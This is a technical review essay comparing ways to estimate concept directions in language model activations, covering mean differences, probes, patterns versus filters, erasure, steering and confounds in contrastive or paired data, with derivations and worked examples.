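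Their performance tests compare the estimator only with the principal component. Averaged over three Llama 2 chat models, its accuracy at picking the true answer on the TruthfulQA benchmark was 62.3%, against 60.7% for the principal component. When used to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the estimator shifted gender and capitalisation in the intended direction, while the principal component shifted both in the opposite direction. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so those two failures may come from a flipped sign rather than a wrong axis. A flipped sign can't explain why the principal component for French versus Spanish pushed the model towards capital letters. These tests don't show that normalising improves on the plain average, which was almost the same vector according to the cosine similarities they measured.

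## What theory says about reading a concept and changing it

The algebra relates the three estimators to one another, but determining which of them matches the concept requires an assumption about how the concept enters the activations. The usual assumption comes from neuroimaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. Classifier weights suit a brain–computer interface, which only has to decode the patient's state accurately, but they can mislead a surgeon who is deciding where to cut and needs to know which measurement channels reflect a brain function.

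### Pattern and filter

Their simplest example has two channels. The first records a signal $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records the distractor alone:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best classifier uses the filter $(1,-1)$. The signal appears only in the first channel, so it moves the recording along $(1,0)$, which is the pattern. A surgeon who took a large weight as a sign of the signal would wrongly cut at the second channel.

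The larger weight can be the misleading one. In another example from the same paper, the class means differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the second because the noise in the two channels is correlated. The second channel's correlation with the label is 0.04, but including it raises the classifier score's correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

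Fel and colleagues carry the distinction over to neural networks in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In a slightly simplified form, their model of an activation is

$$h = y\,v+\varepsilon$$

where $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, $v$ is the pattern, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else in the activation, including other concepts. The covariance of $\varepsilon$ can be anything, but $y$ has to vary independently of $\varepsilon$. Averaging within each class and subtracting gives

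$$\Delta\mu = v+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid y=0]=v$$

The class mean difference and the matched-pair difference therefore both recover the pattern, however the rest of the activation varies. This only requires the average of $\varepsilon$ to be the same in both classes. If it isn't, Δμ also contains confounds, which are the other average differences between the classes.

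For the probe, we can put $v$ in place of Δμ in the earlier formula. With no penalty and enough data for the covariance to have an inverse, the weights are

$$w\;\propto\;\Sigma_T^{-1}v\;\propto\;\Sigma_W^{-1}v$$

which is the filter. The pattern gives the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept, and the filter gives the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation. A ridge probe with a positive penalty estimates neither, except in the limit of a very large λ, where it estimates the pattern.

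The two directions coincide exactly when $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$, because multiplying by the inverse then changes only its length. Fel and colleagues give a stricter condition, equal variance in every direction, which makes the two agree for every possible $v$. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition, but the directions can still differ when the channels have unequal variances. For example, if the pattern is $(1,1)$ and the uncorrelated channels have variances 1 and 4, the filter is $(1,0.25)$, about 31 degrees from the pattern. When the channels are uncorrelated, though, the filter has zero weight wherever the pattern does, which would be enough for the surgeon.

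### Converting a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues also prove that every filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, if we require the part of the data that the scores leave unexplained to be uncorrelated with the scores. With several filters as the columns of a matrix $W$, the patterns are the columns of

$$A=\Sigma_T W\Sigma_s^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance of the scores. For a single filter this reduces to $a\propto\Sigma_T w$, so the researcher only has to multiply the probe by the covariance of the activations.

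Converting an unpenalised probe multiplies its weights by the covariance, which cancels the inverse covariance in them and leaves Δμ, as Sadeghi and Becker also note. A researcher can get the same result without a probe by subtracting the two class means.

The conversion works less well on a ridge probe, where it gives $\Sigma_T(\Sigma_T+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which is close to Δμ only when λ is small. In the earlier two-dimensional example with equal classes, a probe with a very large λ already points along Δμ, and converting it turns it 21.8 degrees away, towards the shared noise. The formula returns the pattern of the probe's score, and this pattern includes the noise because a heavily penalised probe has a noisy score.

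Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, with two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector acts as a filter that computes how active the feature is, and the decoder vector acts as a pattern that writes the feature back into the activation. Fel and colleagues recommend the encoder vector for detecting a concept and the decoder vector for specifying one.

### Why ignoring or erasing a concept requires the pattern

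Fel and colleagues want to train models not to rely on an unwanted concept, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. They need a direction that represents the concept, and they give two arguments for using the pattern.

An affine readout is a score $g^\top h+b$ that the model computes from the activation $h$. If the concept changes from absent to present and everything else stays the same, $h$ moves by the pattern $v$ and the score changes by $g^\top v$. The concept therefore has no effect on the score exactly when the weights $g$ are perpendicular to $v$.

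Making the weights perpendicular to the filter doesn't have this effect. In the two-channel example, a readout with weights $(1,1)$ is perpendicular to the filter $(1,-1)$, but its score is $s+2d$, which rises one for one with the signal. A readout with weights $(0,1)$ isn't perpendicular to the filter, but its score doesn't depend on the signal.

Their other argument concerns erasure. Take activations with the overall mean subtracted, and consider edits that read off one number and subtract that multiple of one vector:

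$$h'=h-(q^\top h)\,d,\qquad q^\top d=1$$

This is called a rank-one edit. The vector $q$ sets how much to subtract and $d$ sets the direction. No linear readout can predict the concept from $h'$ better than a constant if the covariance between $h'$ and $y$ is zero. Writing $c$ for the covariance between $h$ and $y$, we get

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h',y)=c-d\,(q^\top c)$$

This vanishes only if $c$ is a multiple of $d$. Conversely, if $d$ is a multiple of $c$, the condition $q^\top d=1$ makes the two terms cancel. Since $c$ is proportional to the pattern, the edit removes all the linear information exactly when it subtracts along the pattern, for any $q$ that satisfies the condition.

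The ablation described at the start uses the pattern for both jobs. LEACE, an erasure method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, subtracts along the pattern but uses the filter to decide how much. With $d=v$, its reading vector is

$$q=\frac{\Sigma_T^{-1}v}{v^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}v}$$

This $q$ minimises the average squared length of what the edit subtracts, $\lVert v\rVert^2\,q^\top\Sigma_T q$, subject to $q^\top v=1$. LEACE therefore changes the activations least among the rank-one edits that remove all the linear information.

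The two-channel example shows how the edits differ.

| Edit | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | $s+d$ | $d$ |
| Project out the pattern $(1,0)$ | $0$ | $d$ |
| LEACE | $d$ | $d$ |
| Project out the filter $(1,-1)$ | $s/2+d$ | $s/2+d$ |

Projecting out the pattern deletes the whole first channel, including the distractor, while LEACE removes only the signal. Projecting out the filter makes the original probe's score always zero, but it leaves half of the signal in the first channel and moves the other half into the second, which had none before. A new probe can still detect the signal, though with more noise.

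All of this concerns linear information. LEACE makes the two class means equal, but the classes can still have different covariances, and a later nonlinear layer can turn that difference back into a difference in means.

### Belrose's worst-case theorem

A model may use a concept that differs somewhat from the one in the researcher's labels. For example, people who label statements as true share some misconceptions, and the model may track something else that correlates with truth. EleutherAI published a theorem by Nora Belrose on how to steer the model in this situation.

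Suppose the model's representation of the concept corresponds to a linear score $\eta(h)=\beta^\top h+\alpha$, with β unknown. Adding a unit vector $u$ with strength $a$ changes this score by $a\,\beta^\top u$. A researcher who knew β would choose $u$ in the direction of β, because no other unit vector increases the score more. Without β, a cautious researcher might choose the $u$ that maximizes the smallest increase over all plausible values of β.

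The theorem has two conditions. First, the loss that measures how well a score predicts the labels must be convex and monotonic. Monotonic means that a higher score never raises the loss on a positive example and never lowers it on a negative one. Cross-entropy loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines both qualify. Second, the model's score η must be admissible, meaning it predicts the researcher's labels strictly better than the best constant does. This condition is weak enough to allow very noisy labels.

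Every admissible score then satisfies

$$\beta^\top\Delta\mu>0$$

so β lies in the half of the space on Δμ's side. To see why, suppose that $\beta^\top\Delta\mu\le 0$. The average score of the positive examples is then no higher than that of the negative ones. Replace each example's score with the average for its class, which can't increase a convex loss. Then move both class averages to the overall average. This raises the positive examples' score or leaves it alone, and lowers the negative examples' score or leaves it alone, so a monotonic loss can't increase here either. What remains is a constant, so the original score was no better than a constant and wasn't admissible.

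Conversely, any β in that half-space becomes admissible after a suitable positive rescaling and shift. A push along Δμ therefore raises every admissible score. For a push in any other direction, some admissible β has a negative inner product with the push, so that score falls. This makes Δμ the worst-case optimal direction for steering.

The half-space result still holds for squared error, the loss of the ridge probe, even though this loss isn't monotonic, since it penalises a positive example for scoring above 1. A linear score has lower squared error than the best constant only if its covariance with the label is positive, and that covariance is $\pi(1-\pi)\,\beta^\top\Delta\mu$.

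The guarantee is weaker than "optimal" suggests, because it covers only the sign of the change in the score, not its size. Shrinking an admissible β towards zero (and adjusting the constant) leaves it admissible, so the change can be arbitrarily small. The cases that rule out other directions are also extreme. A push 5 degrees away from Δμ is reversed only if β is more than 85 degrees away from Δμ. If we had reason to believe that β is within 60 degrees of Δμ, every direction within 30 degrees of Δμ would also push the score the right way.

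The worst-case analysis also ignores how likely each case is. A model might well read a concept efficiently, with something close to the Fisher discriminant. The filter would then be the strongest push for its length, and in the earlier two-dimensional example Δμ would achieve 78% of the filter's effect. The theorem doesn't count side effects, so it can't show whether they would offset the filter's advantage. It also applies to every admissible score, including unwanted ones. If a score that tracks review length helps to predict the labels, pushing along Δμ raises that score too.

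### The gradient of the behaviour

Belrose's β stands for something that a researcher can measure. Let $f(h)$ be a score for the model's behaviour as a function of the activation at one layer and position, for instance the log-odds of positive against negative words in the next token. For a small push,

$$f(h+\alpha v)\approx f(h)+\alpha\,g^\top v,\qquad g=\nabla f(h)$$

To first order, the effect of a push is its inner product with the gradient $g$. The three estimators use only activations and labels, so none of them measures $g$. If every layer after the one being studied were replaced, the same texts would still produce the same activations at that layer. All three estimates would therefore stay the same, but adding them to the activations could have any effect.

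The pattern $v$ describes how the concept changes the activation, but the effect of steering along it also depends on $g$, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. If $g^\top v$ is close to zero, steering along $v$ will change the output very little. This is one possible explanation for the perfect AUROC and failed steering in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

The pattern still has an advantage over the filter. If an edit to the input changes only the concept, the activation moves by $v$ on average, so $g^\top v$ is the first-order effect of a natural change in the concept through this layer and position. A zero effect along the true pattern therefore suggests that the behaviour doesn't respond to the concept there. A zero effect along the filter is much weaker evidence of this. In the two-channel example, a behaviour with gradient $(1,1)$ responds to the signal but not to a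 push along the filter $(1,-1)$. The filter can also produce an effect when the behaviour doesn't depend on the signal, as happens with gradient $(0,1)$.

A researcher can compute $g$ with one backward pass through the network. Kim and colleagues did a similar computation to get the slope of the output along their concept activation vectors. Steering along $g$ would give the largest first-order change in $f$ for a steering vector of a given length. But $g$ may have little to do with the concept. If $f$ counts positive words, steering along $g$ may make those words more likely without making the review more favourable.

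The gradient also varies from one activation to the next, so adding the same vector can strengthen a behaviour on one prompt and weaken it on another. Because the gradient is local, it can also miss the effect of a large change. For example, if the behaviour is $\max(0,x-3)$ and $x$ is 1, the gradient is zero, yet adding 5 to $x$ raises the behaviour to 3. Fel and colleagues therefore consider seven measures of how much a readout relies on a direction, including the plain gradient, the change in output after deleting the component along the direction, and the change after replacing that component with the one from another example. They prove that for an affine readout, the penalties built on these measures all vanish under the same condition, $g^\top v=0$. The measures can disagree when the readout is nonlinear.

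Sadeghi and Becker offer an indirect check on whether the gradient lines up with Δμ. If the behaviour responded only to the component of a push along Δμ, the effect of pushing along a unit direction would be proportional to the strength of the push times the direction's cosine with Δμ. They used this rule to predict the steering effects, at equal side effect, of 14 directions from the ridge path for two concepts in three models.

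The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 in the six combinations. All 14 directions lie on one smooth path, which makes high correlations easier to get, so the individual values are more informative. For truthfulness in the Qwen model at λ = 10τ, the predicted effect was 0.79 of Δμ's and the measured effect was 0.80. For sentiment in the same model at λ = 100τ, the prediction was 1.19 and the measurement 1.51, so the part of the direction perpendicular to Δμ was also steering the model. In the Gemma model the predictions were too low throughout. For truthfulness at λ = τ, for example, the prediction was 0.33 and the measurement 0.64. The gradient seems to have a substantial component along Δμ in these models, but it doesn't coincide with Δμ.

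### Inner products that connect reading and steering

A reading vector and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of $d$ numbers. If we record one coordinate of the activation in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger, and so does the corresponding entry of any displacement, including Δμ. The corresponding entry of a reading vector must become ten times smaller to keep the scores the same. The result of adding a probe's weights to an activation therefore depends on the units.

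Any positive-definite matrix $M$ defines an inner product $u^\top M v$, which converts a displacement $v$ into the corresponding reading vector $Mv$. The inverse covariance $\Sigma_T^{-1}$ is one such matrix, and it turns the pattern into the filter. With the ordinary inner product, $M=I$ and the two vectors are the same. Researchers who steer with a probe assume this, usually without saying so.

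Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" in 2024 to relate the vectors used for reading a concept to those used for steering it. They aimed to change one concept without changing others. Adding their male-to-female direction should change the difference between the logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) of "king" and "queen", but not the difference between those of "king" and "King".

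Two years later, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that this approach is limited because logit differences are not probabilities. In a three-word vocabulary where "queen" has a logit of 1 and "king" a logit of −1, their logits differ by 2 whatever the logit of the third word, "friend". But the combined probability of "queen" and "king" is 76% if "friend" has a logit of 0, and 13% if it has a logit of 3.

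Their new method, dual steering, starts from the probabilities. It applies to the final activation, from which the model computes the next token:

$$P(\text{token }k\mid h)\propto e^{h^\top\gamma_k}$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the token's unembedding vector, a fixed vector that the model learned for each token. Let $F$ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors when we draw tokens from the model's own prediction at $h$. A small change $\Delta h$ then alters the prediction by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\tfrac12\Delta h^\top F\,\Delta h$. To raise the probe score $w^\top h$ as much as possible for a given divergence, we need

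$$\Delta h\;\propto\;F^{-1}w$$

Dual steering takes many small steps of this form and recomputes $F$ at each one. Park and colleagues prove that, among activations with the desired probe score, the path leads to the one whose predictions diverge least from the original ones, if such an activation exists. If the vocabulary splits cleanly into pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and words unrelated to the concept, the path also disturbs the other content of the prediction least. Both results assume a probe that gives the exact probability of the concept everywhere in the space. Park and colleagues call this requirement stringent and don't address how to find such a probe.

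The tests of dual steering used the language model Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. In one example, the goal was to shift verbs towards the third person. Direct addition of the vector raised the probability of the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability straight from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across the concepts tested, dual steering preserved the rest of the prediction better than direct addition did at the same probability of the target.

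The tests used two mean differences, the ordinary Δμ of the final activations and a difference in average unembedding vectors. For several concepts, adding Δμ directly also kept the divergence in unrelated content low, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift. This fits the view that Δμ is already a displacement and needs conversion less than a probe does.

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour with gradient $g$. A small push of fixed length has the strongest effect on the behaviour when it is along $g$, but a small push with a fixed side effect is strongest along $F^{-1}g$, where $F$ now measures the side effect on whatever text the researcher chooses for that purpose. Two fair comparisons of the same directions can therefore rank them differently if one fixes the length of the push and the other fixes the side effect.

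Haufe's conversion and Park's both turn a probe into a displacement, but they generally give different ones. Haufe's multiplies the probe by the covariance of the activations, so the result depends on how activations vary in the data, while Park's multiplies it by the inverse of $F$, so the result depends on how the output responds. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, $F$ has almost no variance in most directions and no usable inverse, so Park and colleagues add a multiple of the identity to it, much as ridge regression does. Their formula for $F$ also holds only at the final layer, whereas most steering takes place in the middle of the network, where the effect of a displacement on the output depends on all the later layers.

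## Confounds and what matched pairs do about them

Δμ recovers the pattern only if everything else in the activation has the same average in both classes. Data seldom meet this condition unless they are chosen to. Positive reviews, for example, may be longer than negative ones or cover certain genres more often. Matched pairs are built to exclude such confounds, and a ridge probe can partly adjust for them. The class mean difference makes no adjustment, so it is free of confounds only if the chosen texts balance them across the classes.

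### What each estimator assumes

Suppose the concept moves the activation by $v$ and other properties, numbered $k$, move it by $u_k$. If these effects add up, the class mean difference in a large sample is

$$\Delta\mu=v+\sum_k\delta_k\,u_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is how much more of property $k$ the positive class has on average. To get $v$, we need every $\delta_k$ to be zero, even for properties nobody has thought of. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds vectors that swap one word for another in a model's output, names length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between contrast sets.

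The balance must hold in the texts used for the estimate, but it need not hold in the model's training data. Fel and colleagues point out that two concepts can coincide perfectly in the training data and still vary independently in a balanced contrastive set. Such a set helps only if the model has learned separate directions for the two concepts.

The same formula applies to the matched-pair difference, with $\delta_k$ as the average change in property $k$ that the edit causes. The assumption is then that the edit changes only the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) comes close to meeting this assumption by putting 100 subjects per concept into a short template, which gives pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".

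Some concepts are easier to pair than others. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compare unpaired class means for film review sentiment, but for truthfulness they match correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

The ridge probe can tolerate some imbalance if the confound has its own linear direction and disagrees with the label in some examples. Those examples create within-class variance along the confound's direction, so the probe gives that direction less weight. The researcher doesn't have to label the confound or even know about it. However, the adjustment is only partial, and under some conditions it makes the estimated direction worse.

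### A confound that agrees with the label 80% of the time

Let sentiment be the concept and length the confound. Write $s=1$ for a positive review and $s=-1$ for a negative one, and $t=1$ for a long review and $t=-1$ for a short one. The activation is

$$h=s\,v+t\,u+\varepsilon$$

where $v$ and $u$ are unit vectors at right angles and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 in every direction. The classes are equally large, and 80% of the positive reviews are long while 80% of the negative ones are short.

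The average of $t$ is then 0.6 in the positive class and −0.6 in the negative class, so

$$\Delta\mu=2v+1.2u$$

which is $\arctan 0.6=31.0°$ away from $v$. Steering along it moves the activation 0.6 units towards "long" for every unit towards "positive".

For the ridge probe we need the within-class covariance. Sentiment is constant within a class, so the variance along $v$ is just the noise, 1. Length still varies within a class, with variance $1-0.6^2=0.64$, which makes 1.64 along $u$. The ridge formula then gives

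$$w\;\propto\;\frac{2}{1+\lambda}\,v+\frac{1.2}{1.64+\lambda}\,u$$

This is 20.1° from $v$ at λ = 0 and 24.4° at λ = 1, and it approaches 31.0° as λ grows.

If every positive review has a negative partner of the same length, the term $t\,u$ cancels in each difference, and the average tends to $2v$, which is 0° from $v$. If the edit that creates the partner sometimes changes the length too, always in the same direction, the angle from $v$ is the arctangent of the share of pairs affected, which is 5.7° when that share is 10%.

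For an agreement rate $p$, the correlation between length and label is $\rho=2p-1$, and the ridge probe's angle θ from $v$ satisfies

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\rho\,(1+\lambda)}{2+\lambda-\rho^2}$$

| Agreement | Class mean difference | Ridge, λ = 0 | Ridge, λ = 1 | Pairs of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 80% | 31.0° | 20.1° | 24.4° | 0° |
| 90% | 38.7° | 30.5° | 34.1° | 0° |
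| 95% | 42.0° | 37.1° | 39.4° | 0° |
| 100% | 45.0° | 45.0° | 45.0° | 0° |

At 100% agreement the penalty no longer matters. Every long review is positive and every short one negative, so $h=s(v+u)+\varepsilon$. The data would be identical if $u$ were the direction of sentiment and $v$ the direction of length, so no calculation on these activations and labels can determine which is which. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) makes the same point about fully correlated concepts and adds that, in theory, a couple of exceptions are enough to separate them.

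Without a further assumption, the only way to separate sentiment from length is to get texts that the original sample lacks, such as short positive reviews and long negative ones. Matched pairs of equal length supply them, because each long positive review is paired with a long negative one. Generating the missing combinations without pairing them would also work. Pairing reviews already in the sample would not, because no positive review in it has the same length as a negative one.

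The ridge probe's advantage over the class mean difference in this example depends on the noise. The probe keeps some weight on length because length helps predict sentiment when the direct evidence is noisy. If the noise variance were 0.1 in every direction, the probe's angle from $v$ at λ = 0 would fall from 20.1° to 4.6°. But if it were 1 along $v$ and only 0.1 along $u$, length would be the cleaner signal, and the probe would be 39.0° from $v$, further than the class mean difference is. A researcher who doesn't know the confound can't tell which case applies.

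Mueller and colleagues also varied the correlation between concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar that labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They then repeated sentences with a chosen combination, such as positive sentiment and science, until the two had the desired correlation, and trained logistic probes on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The correlation between the probes' scores and the true labels held steady until the concepts were correlated at 0.5, then declined.

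This is encouraging for reading, but a probe's score can hold steady even when its direction changes. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 turns the unpenalised ridge probe 15.9° away from $v$, yet on new reviews with length balanced, its score still correlates with sentiment at 0.68, compared with 0.71 for $v$.

### Audits of contrastive data

Researchers don't always look for confounds once a probe works, though a few papers have checked for them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns of confirmation bias, since people who train a probe on a concept readily assume that it captures that concept.

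Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a case of complete agreement. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. The model nearly always answered "entailment", so it classified none of the 4,957 contradictions in a test set of 16,384 items correctly. To correct this, they averaged the activations for 100 contradiction items that the model got right when given worked examples, and subtracted the average for 100 that it got wrong.

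Every success ends with the word "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment", although the inputs look well matched because both groups consist of contradiction items. The vector might therefore represent better reasoning or just the answer label, and no estimator could separate the two on these data.

Yuan and Vlachos tested whether the vector had improved the model's reasoning by steering it on 500 items for which "entailment" is correct. If the vector had improved the reasoning, these answers should not have changed, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% and the number of false contradictions rose from 2 to 298. Accuracy also fell on a subset of MNLI, a benchmark with natural sentences, from at least 95% to 35.4%. Adding the vector only at the answer label repaired all the contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning repaired none. Replacing the mean difference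 with the first principal component didn't help, as accuracy on the entailment items still fell to 44.2%.

I would put the most weight on the comparison of token positions, because the paper is inconsistent elsewhere.

According to the main text, the successes are mostly entailment items, but that would give the vector the opposite sign, which doesn't fit a push towards "contradiction". The audit used a strength of α = 1.5. The text also reports that no strength repairs the contradictions without ruining the entailments, yet the paper's sweep lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark for strengths from 0.25 to 1. The collapse is therefore well supported at 1.5 but unclear at lower strengths.

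As a control in the same paper, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled the success and failure labels and recomputed the vector. It still flipped the answers, even though shuffling should make the expected difference zero. The remaining difference is sampling noise, which is largest along the axis on which the activations vary most, here probably the answer label. Scaling the vector to a fixed length then makes this noise as strong as the original vector. If this explanation is right, the sign of the shuffled vector is random.

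In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed matched-pair differences from multiple-choice questions in 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. To balance the answer labels, they randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was A or B and, where applicable, Yes or No. For each test question they measured steerability, the slope of the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour as the multiplier on the steering vector rises from −1.5 to 1.5.

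Steerability still depended on the letter and the word. One corrigibility dataset was easier to steer when the target answer was B, and a self-awareness dataset was easier to steer when it was A. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Because the letters were balanced, the average difference between A and B should have largely cancelled out of the vector, so a simple imbalance can't explain the result. Either the behaviour changes the activation differently depending on the letter, or later layers respond differently to the same change. Tan and colleagues conclude that rebalancing the data can't fix this bias, which seems right. However, their models are now old, and multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the effect of letters.

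Pairs can also contain an obvious confound. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer image generators by adding a vector to the encoded prompt. In one example, they computed an age direction from pairs such as "a shot of a young woman" and "a shot of a old man". Using it to make a person look older also changed the person's apparent gender. The edit was cleaner when they used "person" in both prompts and averaged only over the tokens for "young" and "old". Their evidence is example images without measurements, and they changed the wording and the tokens averaged together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

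### What pairs leave in

The edit that turns one member of a pair into the other changes more than the concept. "Happy" and "sad" differ in spelling, frequency and the words they usually appear with, as well as in emotion. If every pair uses the same two words, the wording always changes with the concept, so the average difference contains both. Using many adjectives, as Tigges and colleagues did for film reviews, averages out the peculiarities of single words, but not anything that all the positive words share, such as being shorter than the negative ones.

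*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* also uses pairs of images that show the same scene with only the concept changed. Spelling can't affect such a pair, so a direction found in both text and images is less likely to be an artefact of wording. Image edits have artefacts too, but there is little reason to expect them to match those in text.

Length is a particular risk when a language model writes the partner. If positive rewrites are ten words longer on average, then $\delta_k$ for length is ten words, even if the texts match closely in other ways. Researchers can check for such differences by averaging the change in length, word frequency or any other measurable property across the pairs. Each average should be close to zero.

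Other properties change with the concept because of what the concept means. A review that turns positive also becomes more likely to recommend the film. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in a sentence about the capital of France makes the sentence false and also less common. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together, the data identify neither of them separately. Whether a recommendation is a confound or part of positive sentiment is a question of definition, and more data of the same kind won't settle it. It is sometimes possible to break the link between truth and frequency by writing false sentences that sound commonplace and true ones that sound odd.

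The effect of a concept can also differ between contexts. If the concept moves the activation by $(1,1)$ in half of the contexts and by $(1,-1)$ in the other half, perfect pairs give an average difference of $(1,0)$, which is 45° away from the true change in every context. The matched-pair difference averages the effect over the sampled contexts, so a different mix of contexts would give a different vector. A class mean difference on balanced texts has the same limitation.

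*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows something similar with correct and wrong answers to questions. It draws 80 question pairs from each of two pools, subtracts wrong from correct in each pair, and averages the differences within each pool. The two resulting vectors point in different directions when projected onto the two leading principal components of the differences, so the label "correct" didn't fix a single direction. Scaling each difference to the same length before averaging hardly changes either direction, so a few unusually long differences aren't the cause. The angle between the full vectors is hard to know, because a two-dimensional projection can exaggerate or hide it.

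### Balancing, label swaps and subtraction

Balancing is the most direct remedy when the researcher can label the confound. With 1,000 reviews and 80% agreement, there are 400 long positive, 100 short positive, 100 long negative and 400 short negative reviews. Keeping 100 of each makes the expected mean difference exactly $2v$, but it discards 600 reviews and multiplies the noise variance of the estimate by 2.5. It is better to compute the difference between positive and negative means separately for long and short reviews, then average the two differences. This also gives $2v$ in expectation, but it uses all the reviews and multiplies the noise variance by only 1.56. At 100% agreement two of the four groups are empty, and neither method works.

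Even with many confounds, a dataset doesn't need to include every combination of them if their effects add up. The class mean difference then only requires each confound to have the same average in both classes. If the effects interact, the combinations in each class matter too.

Balanced texts make the ridge probe agree with $v$ in the worked example because $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, but they don't in general. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ were 0.5, Δμ on balanced texts would still be $2v$, but length would add variance along $u$, and the unpenalised probe would be proportional to $v-0.25u$, which is 13.9° from $v$ on the side away from the confound. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, this tilt reduces the noise in the probe's output. It also means that steering along the probe would shorten the reviews slightly.

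A counterfactual label swap balances answer labels by making each answer token stand for the concept in half of the examples and for its absence in the other half, so that the token cancels in the average. Renaming the labels throughout isn't enough. In pilot runs with "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No" as labels, Yuan and Vlachos still got vectors that aligned with the answer tokens. They suggest balanced pools, swapped labels and projecting out the answer tokens' output vectors as possible remedies, but report no results for any of them.

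Balancing their pools would mean including both entailment and contradiction items among the successes and among the failures, so that half of each pool ends with "entailment" and half with "contradiction". This is hard because the model answered 99.7% of 11,427 entailment items correctly, leaving only about 30 failures. The swap that Tan and colleagues applied is easier to carry out because the researcher chooses the letters, but their results show that it removes the average effect of the letter and not its interaction with the concept.

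When the confound has no label, the remaining option is to estimate which variation is shared between classes and subtract it. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, do this with texts for several concepts. They start from $\mu_t-\mu_G$, where $\mu_t$ is the mean activation for the target concept and $\mu_G$ is the average of all the class means. For each class $c$ they also compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, which records how far its activations spread around $\mu_G$ in every direction. They then take the leading eigenvectors of

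$$S_t-\frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}S_c$$

where $N$ is the set of other classes and $r$ sets how heavily their spread counts. Projecting $\mu_t-\mu_G$ onto those eigenvectors keeps the directions in which the target class spreads much more than the others do.

To test this, Xenos and colleagues added a confound to the training data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and relevance combined.

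| Direction | Score with skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_t-\mu_G$, unprojected | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Projected onto the contrastive subspace | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Labelled topic direction removed | 0.583 | 0 |

With balanced topics the unprojected direction scored 0.565. The skew lowered that score by 46%, but lowered the projected direction's score by only 12%. The cosines support topic as the explanation, since they show that the unprojected vector had become mostly a topic vector. This is a single small experiment by the method's inventors, who favoured the method by making the confound strong and giving it a clear direction.

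The method also assumes that the other classes vary along any confounding direction, because it removes only the directions along which they vary. If only the target class has some property, such as a formatting quirk in its texts, the projection would leave that property in the estimate as if it were part of the concept.

Removing a labelled confound direction did slightly better in this test, but it also removes any part of the concept that lies along that direction. In the worked example, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal, projecting $u$ out of Δμ leaves $2v$. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ were 0.5, it would leave a vector 30° from $v$. Balanced texts or well-made pairs avoid this loss.

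### What identification results require of paired data

A concept direction is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it, except for its length and sign. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove an identifiability result for pairs that differ in several unknown concepts. Nobody has to label what changed in each pair, so the requirements are much weaker than those of a clean edit.

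They assume that the activation is a linear function of the concepts. If $a_k$ is the direction of concept $k$ and $c_k$ is the amount by which it changes in a pair, the difference between the two activations is

$$d=\sum_{k\in S}c_k\,a_k$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts that change in that pair. The directions of all the concepts that ever change have to be linearly independent, which limits their number to the dimension of the activation space. The observed changes also have to span all combinations of those concepts.

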